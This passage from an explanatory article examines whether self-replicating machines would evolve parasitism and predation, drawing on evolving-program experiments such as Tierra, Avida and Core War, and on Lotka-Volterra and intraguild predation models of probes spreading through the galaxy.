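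Predation could also begin when machines stop recognising their relatives. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* considers the case in which a large enough copying error makes a probe stop identifying the older type as "self" and treat it as material. Factories that followed the NASA team's advice would need only a small change to prey on their relatives, because they would already dismantle any machine they did not recognise as kin.

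A machine that lost this test altogether would also dismantle its own offspring. With the figures in the table, it would destroy 100 tons of its descendants to gain 20 tons. The mutation can spread only if the machine's offspring are out of reach, or if the machine still recognises them but treats more distant relatives as prey. Gradual drift between lineages could produce the second condition.

Parasitism could also lead to predation. A parasite that controls a factory can use it to build copies of itself or take it apart. In the example above, the factory contains 40,000 kilograms of usable parts, which it could produce in 146 days. If the parasite can keep control for much longer than that, it gains more by leaving the factory running. It should dismantle its host only if the host is about to break down, regain control or be taken over by another parasite. This counts against Forgan's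 premise, because a working machine may be worth more than its parts. However, a parasite needs a host whose constructor can read the parasite's tape, while a predator needs only parts that fit or metal it can melt.

Machines from different makers could attack each other without any mutation. Each may be following its instructions to gather material, and those instructions may not exempt other makers' machines. *Lotka-Volterra Models* notes that probes from several civilisations would treat one another as resources to consume. In David Brin's 1980s story "Lungfish", probes from different species compete in the solar system. Two companies could create the same situation on the Moon if neither programmed its factories to recognise the other's.

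Unrelated machines would have no reason to spare each other as kin, but they would also have fewer parts in common. In the table's example, an attack on a neighbour breaks even when about 31 per cent of the victim's parts fit the attacker, and a foreign machine might yield little more than scrap metal. The attacker would still gain its victim's ground, which could matter more than the parts once free ground had run out.

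Machines that redesigned their own offspring, and so had no need of random mutation, would still have an incentive to exploit others. In an extract that Nautilus published from his 2021 book, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that such machines would still compete with others as capable as themselves, and that "If exploitation pays, exploitation will happen."

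## What happened when self-copying programs were left to evolve?

There are no lunar factories to observe, so the closest thing to direct evidence comes from computer programs that copy themselves. Researchers have let such programs multiply in a computer's memory since 1953, and in many experiments the programs met the conditions for natural selection. The results are real observations, but unlike factories, the programs have no mass, need no ore and can copy themselves in a fraction of a second.

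The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran some of the first such experiments at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He used a row of 512 cells, each empty or holding a whole number. According to Nautilus' *Meet the Father of Digital Life*, he drew the starting numbers from shuffled playing cards. Each number's value and the numbers around it determined where it placed its copies, and other rules determined what happened when two numbers landed in the same cell. Groups of numbers formed that could multiply only together, and Barricelli found parasites among them. His account of the runs, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, appeared in Italian in 1954 and in English in 2026.

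In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), Barricelli warned that his numerical organisms were not alive in the usual sense. Unlike von Neumann's machine, they did not copy themselves; the computer copied them by fixed rules, so no mutation could change how copying worked.

### Tierra

In Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware, the programs copy themselves. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes placing a single program of 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. He had written this ancestor to test the simulator, and it could only copy itself.

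Programs in Tierra find their way around by labels. A label is a short row of instructions of two kinds, 0 and 1, that do nothing when they run. When a program needs one of its routines, the computer searches outward through memory for the right label and continues from there. The ancestor copies itself in five steps:

1. It finds the label 1 1 1 1, which marks its beginning, and the label 1 1 1 0, which marks its end.
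2. It subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
3. It requests a block of free memory of that length.
4. It calls its copying routine, which has the label 1 1 0 0 and copies the program into the block one instruction at a time.
5. It divides, which gives the new program a processor of its own, and then returns to step 3.

The computer gives each program's processor a short turn. Only the owner of a block of memory can write in it, but any program can read the code there and run it.

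To cause mutations, Ray had the computer flip one random bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions it ran, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. Copying errors affected between 3 and 8 per cent of the ancestor's offspring. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs had filled four-fifths of the memory, and a routine called the reaper began to remove them. It generally removed the oldest first, but programs that kept producing errors moved up its list.

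A single flipped bit was enough to produce a parasite. If the third symbol in the copying routine's label changes from 0 to 1, the label becomes 1 1 1 0, which marks the end of the program. A program with this mutation therefore calculates its length as 45 instructions. Its offspring contains only those first 45, which include the code for measuring itself, requesting memory and dividing, but not the code for copying.

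This short program cannot reproduce on its own. But when it calls for the label 1 1 0 0, the computer searches 200 to 400 instructions in each direction, and in a crowded memory it is likely to find the copying routine of a nearby ancestor. The short program's processor then runs that routine, which copies the short program because the processor still holds that program's position and length. The routine then sends the processor back to where the call was made, and the short program divides. This parasite harms its host only by filling the memory faster, since it has 45 instructions to copy instead of 80. The host loses no code or processor time.

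At Ray's error rates, that bit should flip in one of the programs filling memory about once every 3,000 to 6,000 copies, or every three to five million instructions. Ray found that parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions.

The parasites did not eliminate their hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, and their failed calls moved them up the reaper's list. The two populations rose and fell in cycles until further mutations produced programs that broke this pattern.

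| Program | Instructions | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant host | 79 | The first parasite soon died out in its company |
| Second parasite | 51 | It could live on the resistant host, while 14 related types could not |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | It captured the processors of parasites |
| Social program | 61 | It could copy itself only next to its own kind |
| Cheat | 27 | It sat between two social programs and captured the processor that passed between them |

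A parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine as it would an ordinary host's, but the routine sends the parasite's processor to the hyper-parasite's reproduction code instead of back to the parasite. That code loads the hyper-parasite's position and length into the processor, which from then on makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The programs that remained were close relatives, and social programs spread among them until cheats appeared. The NASA team had expected something similar of machines, in which relatives would help each other and deceivers would then exploit that help. Ray, however, thought the social programs succeeded because cooperation let them use shorter labels and so become smaller.

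Ray had not programmed any of these relationships or rewarded programs for exploiting others, but his rules shaped what could evolve. When every program received turns of equal length, selection favoured short programs, and small parasites multiplied. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware Messenger. When Ray made each turn proportional to the program's length, the population eventually shifted to programs of 400 to 800 instructions.

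Ray's rule about memory mattered even more. Programs could run each other's code but not overwrite it, so they could become parasites but never predators. Ray chose this protection because programs in earlier simulations had destroyed one another on contact.

### Parasites and predators in Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. It gives each program a private memory. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, its main addition to Tierra's design is that researchers can reward programs with extra processor time for doing calculations. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that Avida keeps parasitic and free-living programs separate, so parasites do not evolve from free-living programs and experimenters have to supply them. Experiments in Avida can therefore show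 what parasites do to their hosts, but not how parasitism begins.

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) compared 50 populations of self-copying programs that had parasites with 50 that did not. A host obtained resources by computing at least one of nine logical functions. A parasite could infect a host only if the two had a function in common, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time. Harder functions gave a host no more resources than easy ones, but hosts still evolved the hardest function, which takes nearly 20 precisely interacting instructions, in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of those without.

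Hosts became more complex alongside parasites because many of the parasites could still infect earlier types of host, so hosts could not escape by returning to a function they had abandoned. They had to evolve a new one, and the functions still unused were mostly the harder ones. To test this explanation, the team ran a version in which only one mutant survived each step, which eliminated the store of older parasites. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts that evolved without parasites.

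Parasites died out in 12 of the 50 populations. If factories went through such a contest, they might become much more elaborate without producing more for their owners.

In *From Cues to Signals* (2014), Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues came closer to predation by adding an attack instruction to Avida's language. None of the ancestors had it, but mutation could insert it, and a program that ran it could consume the program in front of it. Every program needed ten units of resources to reproduce, and predators evolved when they received a quarter of what their victims had gathered. When the team reduced the share to a tenth, most populations failed to evolve a stable group of predators within a run of about 4,200 generations, particularly if some of the prey were highly poisonous.

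How much a lunar factory gains by attacking its neighbour likewise depends on how many of the victim's parts it can use. No single percentage marks the limit, however. *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History*, another Avida study, describes trials in which predators received only 10 per cent. Both studies also protected the prey. Lehmann and colleagues blocked all attacks when fewer than 900 prey were left, because predators in a small world with no hiding places can wipe out their food supply.

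Their experiment also tested deception. Half of the prey were poisonous, and a quarter were harmless but could evolve to change their appearance. When the poison was strong, predators evolved to avoid the poisonous prey, and those harmless prey evolved to look poisonous. When the poison was weak, they did not clearly favor that disguise. This supports the NASA team's view that false signs will spread once other machines act on the true ones, although the experimenters had supplied both the sign and the instruction for faking it.

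### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that someone wrote. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. In every round, the computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and separated the two halves again. The programming language had ten instructions, two of which copied a byte from one place to another, and most byte values did nothing.

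Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. They took over about as often without random mutation, because the programs changed one another as they ran.

Memory in this system has no protection and no empty space, so a program can copy itself only by overwriting its partner, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call "food". Once replicators fill the memory, they can multiply only by overwriting each other. The overwritten program provides space instead of parts, so the closest comparison is a factory that clears a neighbour off its site because no free ground is left.

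A version based on the Z80, a real microprocessor, produced a succession of replicators. Early ones copied themselves two bytes at a time, and several variants often coexisted. Later ones, which used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, replaced them. A language with only one instruction produced no replicators, even after billions of executions. When the team added a replicator written by hand, it often took over quickly. The shortest one they could write in this language was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version, and they suspect that replicators this long are too rare to arise by chance.

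The team concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had also found self-copying Lisp programs through random search. The 2024 study could detect a replicator only after it had taken over, so it could not separate a replicator's first appearance from its spread.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two of the earlier authors, solved this in *BFF* by testing programs one at a time. They ran each program against random strings for five generations and checked how much of it remained intact. When programs interacted, the first replicator appeared after an average of five million tests. It took 29 million tests with completely random strings, but only 450,000 with strings in which half of the bytes were instructions. Chance is therefore at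 least as good as interaction at finding replicators if the strings contain the right proportion of instructions. Replicators still need interaction to spread, because they spread by writing over other programs.

Engineers would design the seed of a lunar factory, so the origin of the first replicator matters less there than its early survival. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one working replicator in a fresh memory, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. In many of the other runs, another program probably overwrote it first. An accident could also destroy a factory with a useful mutation before it had made any copies.

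### Programs written to fight

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which players write programs, called warriors, that try to destroy each other in a shared memory of typically 8,000 cells. A warrior can stop an opponent by writing an instruction in its path that halts whatever runs it. The last warrior running wins.

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write new warriors and modify existing ones. A search algorithm kept those that scored best. The researchers defined the score, which divided points at each moment among the warriors still running, so a warrior gained by surviving and by stopping others. In each round, the algorithm evolved a new champion against earlier champions, which stayed fixed.

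Warriors that the model wrote without any evolution defeated an average of 1.7 per cent of 294 warriors designed by people. A warrior evolved for 1,000 steps against a single opponent could defeat or tie with an average of 27.9 per cent of them. Over repeated rounds against a growing list of champions, warriors performed better against opponents they had not faced before. Their behaviour also became slightly more similar across 96 separate runs, although their code did not.

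Past opponents affected how the warriors evolved, as they had for Avida's hosts. Sometimes three warriors formed a cycle in which each beat one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. These cycles were 77 per cent less common when a new warrior had to fight as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest.

The experiment bred programs for combat rather than leaving them to natural selection. Some warriors copy themselves around the memory because this makes them harder to stop, but the algorithm selects which ones enter the next round, and warriors gain no parts by stopping an opponent. The experiment therefore cannot show that machines would turn hostile without being instructed to, but it does show that inherited changes need not be random. A factory that redesigned its own offspring could make similarly large and purposeful changes, and what it selected for would depend on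 the goal it was given.

### Evolution in real robots

Embodied evolution runs the evolutionary process on physical robots instead of in simulation. In 2002, Richard Watson, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described an experiment at Brandeis University with eight small robots that had to find a lamp. Each robot's controller depended on a set of numbers. Robots that reached the lamp more often broadcast their numbers more often, with small random changes, and were less likely to accept numbers from others. The evolved controllers outperformed one the team had designed by hand.

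In 2012, Nicolas Bredeche and colleagues published a method for evolving robots' control programs without setting them a task, and tried it on 20 real robots. Each robot broadcasts its program to any robot it comes near. At the end of a fixed period, it discards its own program and picks one at random from those it has received. Programs are therefore selected only for reproduction, and those that bring their robots into contact with many others tend to leave more copies, whether or not this is useful to anyone.

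Only the control programs multiplied in these experiments. The number of robots stayed the same, and people had built all of them. A successful program spread by replacing the program in another robot. By contrast, the robots Wyder and colleagues built at Columbia can add parts to their bodies but have no program that offspring could inherit.

### From programs to factories

When a system's rules let programs exploit one another, exploitation often evolved, and its form depended on those rules. On the Moon, nothing stops a machine from dismantling its neighbour or loading a tape into it unless engineers protect against this. That is a good reason to treat the programs as a guide to machines, though they are a weaker guide to how soon exploitation would appear and how much the exploiters would gain.

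Useful mutations were unusually easy to find in Tierra. Almost any mutation in ordinary machine code produces a program that does not work, so Ray gave Tierra's language only 32 instructions and made programs find routines by labels instead of exact addresses. By contrast, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues recount that the creators of an earlier system, Coreworld, seeded it with a fairly complex self-copying program, and mutations during copying drove that program to extinction.

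A lunar factory's tape would also be far longer. Tierra's first parasite arises when one particular bit of the ancestor's 400 changes. If a factory's tape held 10¹² bits and its copier misread one bit in a trillion, a particular bit would change about once in a trillion copies, but the Moon has room for only about three billion factories. A longer tape may, however, offer more ways to produce a parasite. If changing any one of a million bits would do it, the first parasite should appear after about a million copies, which takes 20 doublings. Nobody knows how many bits could have this effect, and error correction could make every such change rarer.

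Ray found that once parasites had evolved, genetic change could continue without experimenters adding random bit flips, because parasites copied inaccurately and moved pieces of code between programs. A machine parasite that loaded tapes into many hosts might mix the hosts' designs in the same way.

Ray's laptop needed about a quarter of a second to run one copying cycle of the ancestor program in Tierra, so it could make some 350,000 copies in a day. A lunar factory and its descendants, doubling in number every year, would need about 18 years to make that many.

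A program in Tierra is both the machine and the tape of instructions that the machine copies. The first parasite left out 35 of the 80 instructions, so it had 44 per cent less to copy. A factory that dropped the same share of its tape would save very little work, because nearly all the work of copying a factory is in building its 100 tons of hardware. It would have to leave out machinery instead, and then carry its materials to another factory's assembly line.

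Machine hosts would also evolve resistance sooner. The first parasitic program did its hosts no direct harm, because two processors can run the same copying routine at once. A lathe cannot make parts for two factories at the same time, so a machine parasite would reduce its host's output from the start, and selection for resistance should be strong. Avida's parasites, which take 80 per cent of a host's processor time, are a better model than that first parasite in this respect.

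Distance would slow the spread of replicators. In the random-code experiment, any program could meet any other, and a replicator that survived could typically take over half the memory in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the population. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues arranged the programs on a grid and let them interact only with near neighbours, the time became proportional to the grid's side length. Factories spreading over the ground would be more like the programs on the grid. Between asteroids, a parasite that consisted only of a tape would have an advantage over a predator, because it could cross by radio if the host loaded what it received.

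## What would predation do to the number of machines?

In Tierra, parasites and hosts rose and fell in cycles for a time, because parasites could not copy themselves when hosts were scarce. Ecologists have used equations to describe similar cycles between predators and prey since the 1920s. Two papers apply these equations to self-replicating probes, which tests Chyba and Hand's suggestion that predators would hold the machines back. In both models, machines remain in the galaxy. In Forgan's model, prey and predators can coexist. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, by Chen, Ni and Ong, the predators wipe out the original probes and replace them.

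### The Lotka-Volterra model

The equations come partly from work on fish in the Adriatic. *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* recounts that the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra had figures, which Umberto D'Ancona had gathered, for the 1903 to 1923 catches at Trieste, Venice and Fiume. Volterra pictured big fish and small fish colliding at random, like molecules in a gas, with the big fish having a certain chance of eating the small one at each collision. Alfred Lotka had already reached the same equations through his work on chemical reactions.

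For a population of N prey machines and P predators, the Lotka-Volterra model is

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = faNP − wP

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. The term rN is the growth of the prey when nothing attacks them, assuming they never run short of raw material. The term aNP is the number of prey that predators destroy each year. It contains the product of N and P because twice as many prey, or twice as many predators, means twice as many encounters. The constant a is the share of the prey that one predator destroys in a year, and f is the number of new predators produced from each machine destroyed. The last term, wP, is the number of predators that wear out each year. With no prey, only this term remains in the second equation, and the predators dwindle to nothing.

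Both populations stay constant when

N = w/(fa) and P = r/a

Suppose that prey factories double every year if left alone, so that r is 0.69. Each predator destroys 1 per cent of the prey a year, each destroyed factory supplies 40 per cent of the parts for a new predator, and a tenth of the predators wear out annually. The populations then balance at 25 prey and 69 predators. The prey build about 17 factories a year, and the predators destroy the same number. Parts from the destroyed factories make about seven new predators, which replace the seven that wear out.

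The number of prey at this balance does not depend on how fast they copy themselves. If engineers doubled r, there would still be 25 prey, but their faster copying would support more predators, 139 in all.

Volterra also found that removing predators and prey at the same rate helps the prey. If an owner scrapped 5 per cent of all machines each year without checking which were predators, the balance would shift to about 38 prey and 64 predators. His finding explained why sharks and other predators made up more of the catch in D'Ancona's figures when the First World War kept fishing boats in port.

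Away from the balance, the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Plentiful prey feed a growing number of predators, which then reduce the prey, starve and decline, so that the prey recover. For small swings, one cycle takes 2π/√(rw), or about 24 years in the example. The size of the swings depends on how far from the balance the populations start, and it never changes because nothing in the equations damps the swings.

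*Asymptotic stability of a modified Lotka-Volterra model with small immigrations* mentions that ecologists have used the Lotka-Volterra model to explain the rise and fall of snowshoe hares and Canadian lynx, estimated from yearly fur counts, and that predatory mites have coexisted with their prey for long periods in experiments. But ecologists have moved on to more detailed models. One reason, which *OFFl Models* points out, is that a Lotka-Volterra predator never gets full. If there are ten times as many prey, it eats ten times as many. But a machine that needs 50 days to capture and dismantle a factory can make at most seven attempts a year, however many factories surround it.

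### Fractions of a machine

The equations treat populations as continuous quantities, so they allow fractions of a machine, which matters when the swings are large. If n is the number of prey divided by the number at the balance, n − ln n is the same when prey are at their highest and lowest numbers in a cycle. The table applies this to a star where the balance is 1,000 prey.

| Highest number of prey | Lowest number of prey |
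|---|---|
| 2,000 | 406 |
| 5,000 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 |
| 20,000 | 0.00004 |

In the last two rows, the prey in the equations recover from a number so low that real machines would be extinct. *Atto-Foxes and Other Minutiae* (Fowler, 2021) describes the same problem in a model of fox rabies. The model predicted a density of 10⁻¹⁸ rabid foxes per square kilometre, which the statistician Denis Mollison called the "atto-fox" problem.

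A model that counts individuals and treats each birth and death as random can give a very different forecast from equations that leave out chance. *Stochastic diffusion using mean-field limits to approximate master equations* compares the two approaches for a system in which prey growth has a limit. The equations without chance predict no extinctions, while the random model gives a probability that both populations will have disappeared by any given time.

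Fowler suggests that such models need a reservoir from which the lost population can return. For probes, other stars could be that reservoir. If predators wiped out the prey around one star and then died out, prey from a neighbouring star could resettle it. Whether predation empties a region therefore depends partly on how machines move between stars.

### Forgan's network of stars

Forgan placed 500 stars in the Galactic Habitable Zone, the part of the Milky Way that astronomers consider most suitable for life, and joined them into a network. Each star has its own populations of prey and predators, and both can travel along the links to other stars. In the notation used above, the equations for one star have the form

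dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP + arrivals − departures

dP/dt = faNP − wP + arrivals − departures

K is the carrying capacity, the largest number of prey that the star's resources can sustain. When N is small, the factor 1 − N/K is close to 1 and the prey multiply freely. As N approaches K, the factor falls towards zero and growth stops.

Leaving travel aside, the balance for a single star is

N = w/(fa) and P = (r/a)(1 − N/K)

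With the values that Forgan chose, a star has a capacity of 20,000 prey, and the populations balance at 1,000 prey and about 430 predators. Predation therefore cuts the prey to 5 per cent of capacity. If all 500 stars settled at this balance, they would hold 500,000 prey and about 215,000 predators. A search around any one star would then have about 1,430 probes to find.

A star with twice the capacity would still have 1,000 prey, because the predators would consume all the extra growth. The number of predators would rise only from about 430 to 440.

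The limit on growth also makes the cycles shrink over time. When prey rise above their equilibrium level, crowding slows their growth, so each swing is a little smaller than the last. This effect is weak if predators keep the prey far below capacity, as they do here. If r is 0.5 and w is 1 per million years, the formulas give a cycle of 9.1 million years, and the swings shrink to 8 per cent of their initial size after 200 million years and to less than 1 per cent after 400 million.

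Forgan varied the growth rate, the capacity and the rate at which probes left each star, and his own runs showed behaviour on the same scale. Where the populations oscillated, the periods were between 8.6 and 9.17 million years. The network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, a short time in a galaxy more than ten billion years old. Lasting oscillations depended sensitively on the values chosen. More often, the populations reached a steady balance, both at individual stars and across the network, in some cases with more prey than predators.

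Cycles this long require slow machines. For a cycle to last nine million years, copying and wear must take something like a million years, whereas Freitas's design for an interstellar probe takes 500 years to build each copy. If prey doubled every 500 years and predators lasted 1,000 years on average, the same formula would give a cycle of about 5,300 years. Faster machines would have shorter cycles, but that alone would not make them rarer.

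Forgan concluded that predation does not solve the Fermi paradox, because many stable outcomes leave large numbers of prey in the galaxy. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, likewise expects predation to make the probe population oscillate but not die out.

If predators became a thousand times better at finding prey and everything else stayed the same, the balance around each star would fall from 1,000 prey to one. The number of predators would also fall, from about 430 to less than one, because they would have used up their food. At such low numbers, chance would soon eliminate one population or both. Predators could therefore happen to wipe out the prey around a star, but they would not survive there afterwards if they had nothing else to live on.

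### Predators that can also mine

Unlike a fox, which starves when the rabbits run out because it cannot live on grass, a mutant probe could probably still mine. Chen, Ni and Ong therefore let the predators in their model keep multiplying after the original probes are gone.

Their model also accounts for where predators come from. The original probes produce them through copying errors, so the model needs no predators at the beginning. With g for the predators' growth from mining, after wear, and m for the rate at which mutation turns prey into predators, both changes can be written as

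dN/dt = (r − m)N − aNP

dP/dt = gP + mN + faNP

Only the change to the first term of the second equation determines what happens to the prey. In the basic model that term was −wP, so predators declined when they had no prey. It is now +gP, so they multiply even without prey.

To see what this does, look for a balance, or fixed point, at which neither population changes. One is N = 0 and P = 0, an empty galaxy, and a single probe is enough to upset it. For any other balance, the first equation requires

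P = (r − m)/a

Putting this into the second equation gives

N = −gP/(m + faP)

If g is positive, N is negative, which is impossible for a number of probes, so the two types cannot reach a steady balance. If predators cannot live by mining alone, as in Forgan's model, g is negative, N is positive and a balance exists, which is why his prey survive.

The first equation also shows that prey increase while there are fewer than (r − m)/a predators and decrease when there are more. In the run that Chen, Ni and Ong present, this threshold is 1.98 in the model's units. Predators that can mine keep multiplying after they pass it, so the prey never recover as they could if a shortage of prey starved the predators.

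The prey collapse quickly. If r is 1, undisturbed prey multiply 2.7 times in one unit of time. With m at 0.01 and a at 0.5, the threshold is again 1.98. Suppose the predators are slightly worse miners than the prey, with g at 0.95. One unit of time after the predators reach the threshold, at most 52 per cent of the prey are left. At most 2 per cent are left after two units, and less than one in a million after three. These are upper limits because the calculation ignores the extra predators produced by eating prey and by further mutation.

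The total number of machines still keeps growing. Once the original probes are gone, the predators multiply at the rate g, which in this example is only 5 per cent below the original probes' rate. In the time a population without predators would take to double 100 times, the predators would double about 95 times. There would be about 30 times fewer machines, but an astronomer would see them everywhere in either case. Chen, Ni and Ong therefore think that predation explains the absence of probes even less well than Forgan had found.

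The outcome is much worse for whoever sent the probes than in Forgan's model. The machines that spread through the galaxy descend from the original probes, but the type the senders designed no longer exists.

However, the equations leave out distance, so any predator can meet any prey. Wiley argues in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) that predators could not overtake probes spreading outward in all directions, so extinction around one star need not mean extinction everywhere.

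### When predator and prey share a resource

The model also leaves out any limit on raw material. The mining rate g stays the same however many machines are digging, although a predator that mines competes with its prey for soil, sunlight and ground. Ecologists call this combination of competition and predation intraguild predation. In deserts, for example, spiders and scorpions hunt the same insects and also eat one another.

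Holt and Polis (1997), in *A Theoretical Framework for Intraguild Predation*, combined standard models of competition with models of predation to find when two such species can live together. In general, the prey should be better than the predator at exploiting the shared resource, and the predator should gain substantially from eating the prey. Otherwise one of them is likely to disappear.

When neither type attacks the other, machines use up a resource until just enough is left for new copies to replace those that wear out. The type that can get by on less of the resource then wins, because it reduces the supply to a level at which its rival declines. If that type is the predator, the prey die out, because they are already losing the competition for the resource and the predators are eating them too. If it is the prey, the predator can make up for its poorer mining by hunting.

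Ruggieri and Schreiber (2005), in *The Dynamics of the Schoener-Polis-Holt Model of Intra-Guild Predation*, worked out every lasting outcome for one version of the theory. If both types find the resource equally often and wear out at the same rate, their equations can be reduced to

dN/dt = (R − w − aP)N

dP/dt = (qR − w + faN)P

R = S/(1 + N + P)

R is the amount of the resource available at any moment, in suitable units, and it falls as the number of machines rises. S is the rate at which new supplies arrive. The factor q is how efficiently predators turn the resource into copies, relative to prey. If q is 0.5, a predator makes half as many copies as a prey machine from the same material, perhaps because it carries heavy equipment for attacking others.

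The table shows what happens when w is 0.1, a is 0.001, f is 0.4 and q is 0.5. The values are illustrative.

| Supply S | Prey if no predators exist | Prey with predators | Predators | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 99 | 0 | None |
| 16 | 159 | 79 | 37 | −27% |
| 25 | 249 | 0 | 124 | −50% |

In this example the two types live together only if the supply S is between 12.6 and 20.2. Below that range there are too few prey to support a predator that mines badly, and above it predators become so numerous that the prey cannot survive their attacks. Holt and Polis also found that coexistence is most likely at intermediate levels of supply.

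How wide this range is depends on the predators. The formulas that Ruggieri and Schreiber give for when each type can invade the other's territory lead, in this simplified case, to a short approximate condition:

f > q²

If each victim supplies 40 per cent of a new predator, some range of supplies guarantees coexistence only when q is below about 0.63. A mutant that had just begun attacking others, and still had all its ancestors' mining equipment, might have a q of 0.95. It would need to turn at least 90 per cent of each victim into a new predator for such a range to exist. Newly evolved predators should therefore tend to replace their prey where supplies are ample. Coexistence becomes more plausible if they later specialise in hunting and lose some of their mining ability.

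With q at 0.8 and f at 0.4, whichever type settles first keeps the other out if the supply S is between about 3.3 and 5.1. Established prey leave too little material for a few arriving predators, while established predators destroy arriving prey faster than the prey can multiply. Two asteroids with identical soil and sunlight could therefore end up with different machines, depending on which type landed first.

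In the same equations, R cannot settle above w/q, because above that level predators could multiply by mining alone and would bring R back down. The total number of machines therefore cannot settle much below q times the number that would exist without predators. If predators mine 95 per cent as well as prey, predation reduces the population by at most about 5 per cent. If they mine half as well, the reduction is about half, as in the last row of the table. Only predators that can barely mine could cause a reduction as large as the one in Forgan's model.

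The equations with a shared resource also show how the two papers on probes are compatible. The predators' growth rate from mining is qR − w, which varies with R. At an empty site R is high, so the rate is positive and mining predators can multiply, as Chen, Ni and Ong assume. Once prey have filled the site, R falls to 0.1. With q at 0.5, the rate becomes −0.05, and the same predators need prey to survive, as Forgan assumes. Forgan's result therefore applies to crowded sites where the prey are clearly better miners. Chen, Ni and Ong's result applies to sites that are still filling up, and also to crowded sites if the predators mine about as well as the prey.

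The rule of Holt and Polis need not hold if the prey have a resource of their own. Holt and Huxel (2007), in *Alternative Prey and the Dynamics of Intraguild Predation*, added such resources to the models and found that prey could then survive even if they were worse than the predators at using the shared one. A factory would have this protection if it could process ores that predators cannot. A resource that only the predators can use has the opposite effect, because it keeps up their numbers when prey are scarce and makes it easier for them to eliminate the prey.

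The outcome is less certain in ecology than these conditions suggest. Ruggieri and Schreiber proved that populations in their model always settle at a balance, but Holt and Polis found unstable swings in another version, even when each species could increase from small numbers. Holt and Huxel add that some field studies confirm the predictions and others do not. Many natural communities of this kind persist although simple models predict that they would collapse, perhaps because animals change their behaviour or because new arrivals from elsewhere make up for local extinctions.

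### What would happen if the machines changed

In Forgan's model, populations grow and shrink but the machines themselves don't change. In Chen, Ni and Ong's model, the only change is from prey into predator. Among evolving programs, hosts became resistant to parasites, and parasites evolved ways around that resistance. Neither paper includes this mutual adaptation, which would affect the two models differently.

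Suppose prey evolve a defence that halves the number of successful attacks and has no drawbacks. In Forgan's model, the prey population around a star would settle at 2,000 instead of 1,000. Predators would also increase, from about 430 to 810, because they could consume more of the prey's growth before crowding stopped it. In the model with mining predators, the same defence would double the threshold at which prey begin to decline, from 1.98 to 3.96. The predators would reach it after only one more doubling, and each further halving of their success would delay the decline by the same short time.

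Predators could also begin to attack one another. In the model by Chen, Ni and Ong, the total number of machines keeps growing because the victorious predators leave each other alone. If they instead attacked their own type as readily as they had attacked the prey, with each victim again supplying 40 per cent of a new machine, every attack would remove 60 per cent of a machine from the population. With the values used above, the predator population would stop growing at g/(0.6a), or about 3.2 units, not far above the threshold for wiping out the prey.

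Selection should work against indiscriminate hostility, since a machine that spares its own offspring leaves more descendants. More likely, a new type would arise that recognised its own members and preyed on the previous type, and it would later be replaced in the same way. The total number of machines could keep growing through any number of these replacements. But if many mutually hostile types shared one place, the number there might level off well before raw material ran out, and the conclusion that predation hardly reduces the number of machines would no longer hold there.

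The effect of predators also depends on when they appear. Forgan puts them into the network at the start, so they can restrain the prey from early on. If they evolved only after the prey had reached the capacity of 20,000, they would have a huge food supply as they multiplied. In the basic equations, a population that peaks at 20 times its equilibrium later falls to far less than one machine. Late predators might therefore cause a wave of local extinctions instead of a gradual approach to 1,000 prey per star, and the outcome would depend on how quickly replacements arrived from other stars.

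Nobody has measured any of the constants in these models, because no such machines exist. Forgan's 1,000 prey per star is w/(fa), which combines how quickly predators wear out, how much of each victim they can use and how easily they find prey. If predators lasted ten times as long, used ten times as much of each victim and found prey ten times as easily, the balance would be one prey per star. If all three changed tenfold the other way, it would be a million. Since a star can support only 20,000, the predators would starve, and there would be as many prey as if predation had never evolved.

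## What would competition do to the spread of machines and to the resources of space?

Wiley argues in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that predators could not overtake spreading probes because of how both would move through the galaxy.

### Pursuit across the galaxy

Probes would leave home in every direction at top speed, stop at a star only to make copies, and send the copies further out. Predators would not catch up during those stops, because they would have to stop and copy themselves too. By contrast, a lion can catch a zebra because the zebra rests, feeds and does not keep running away from one place.

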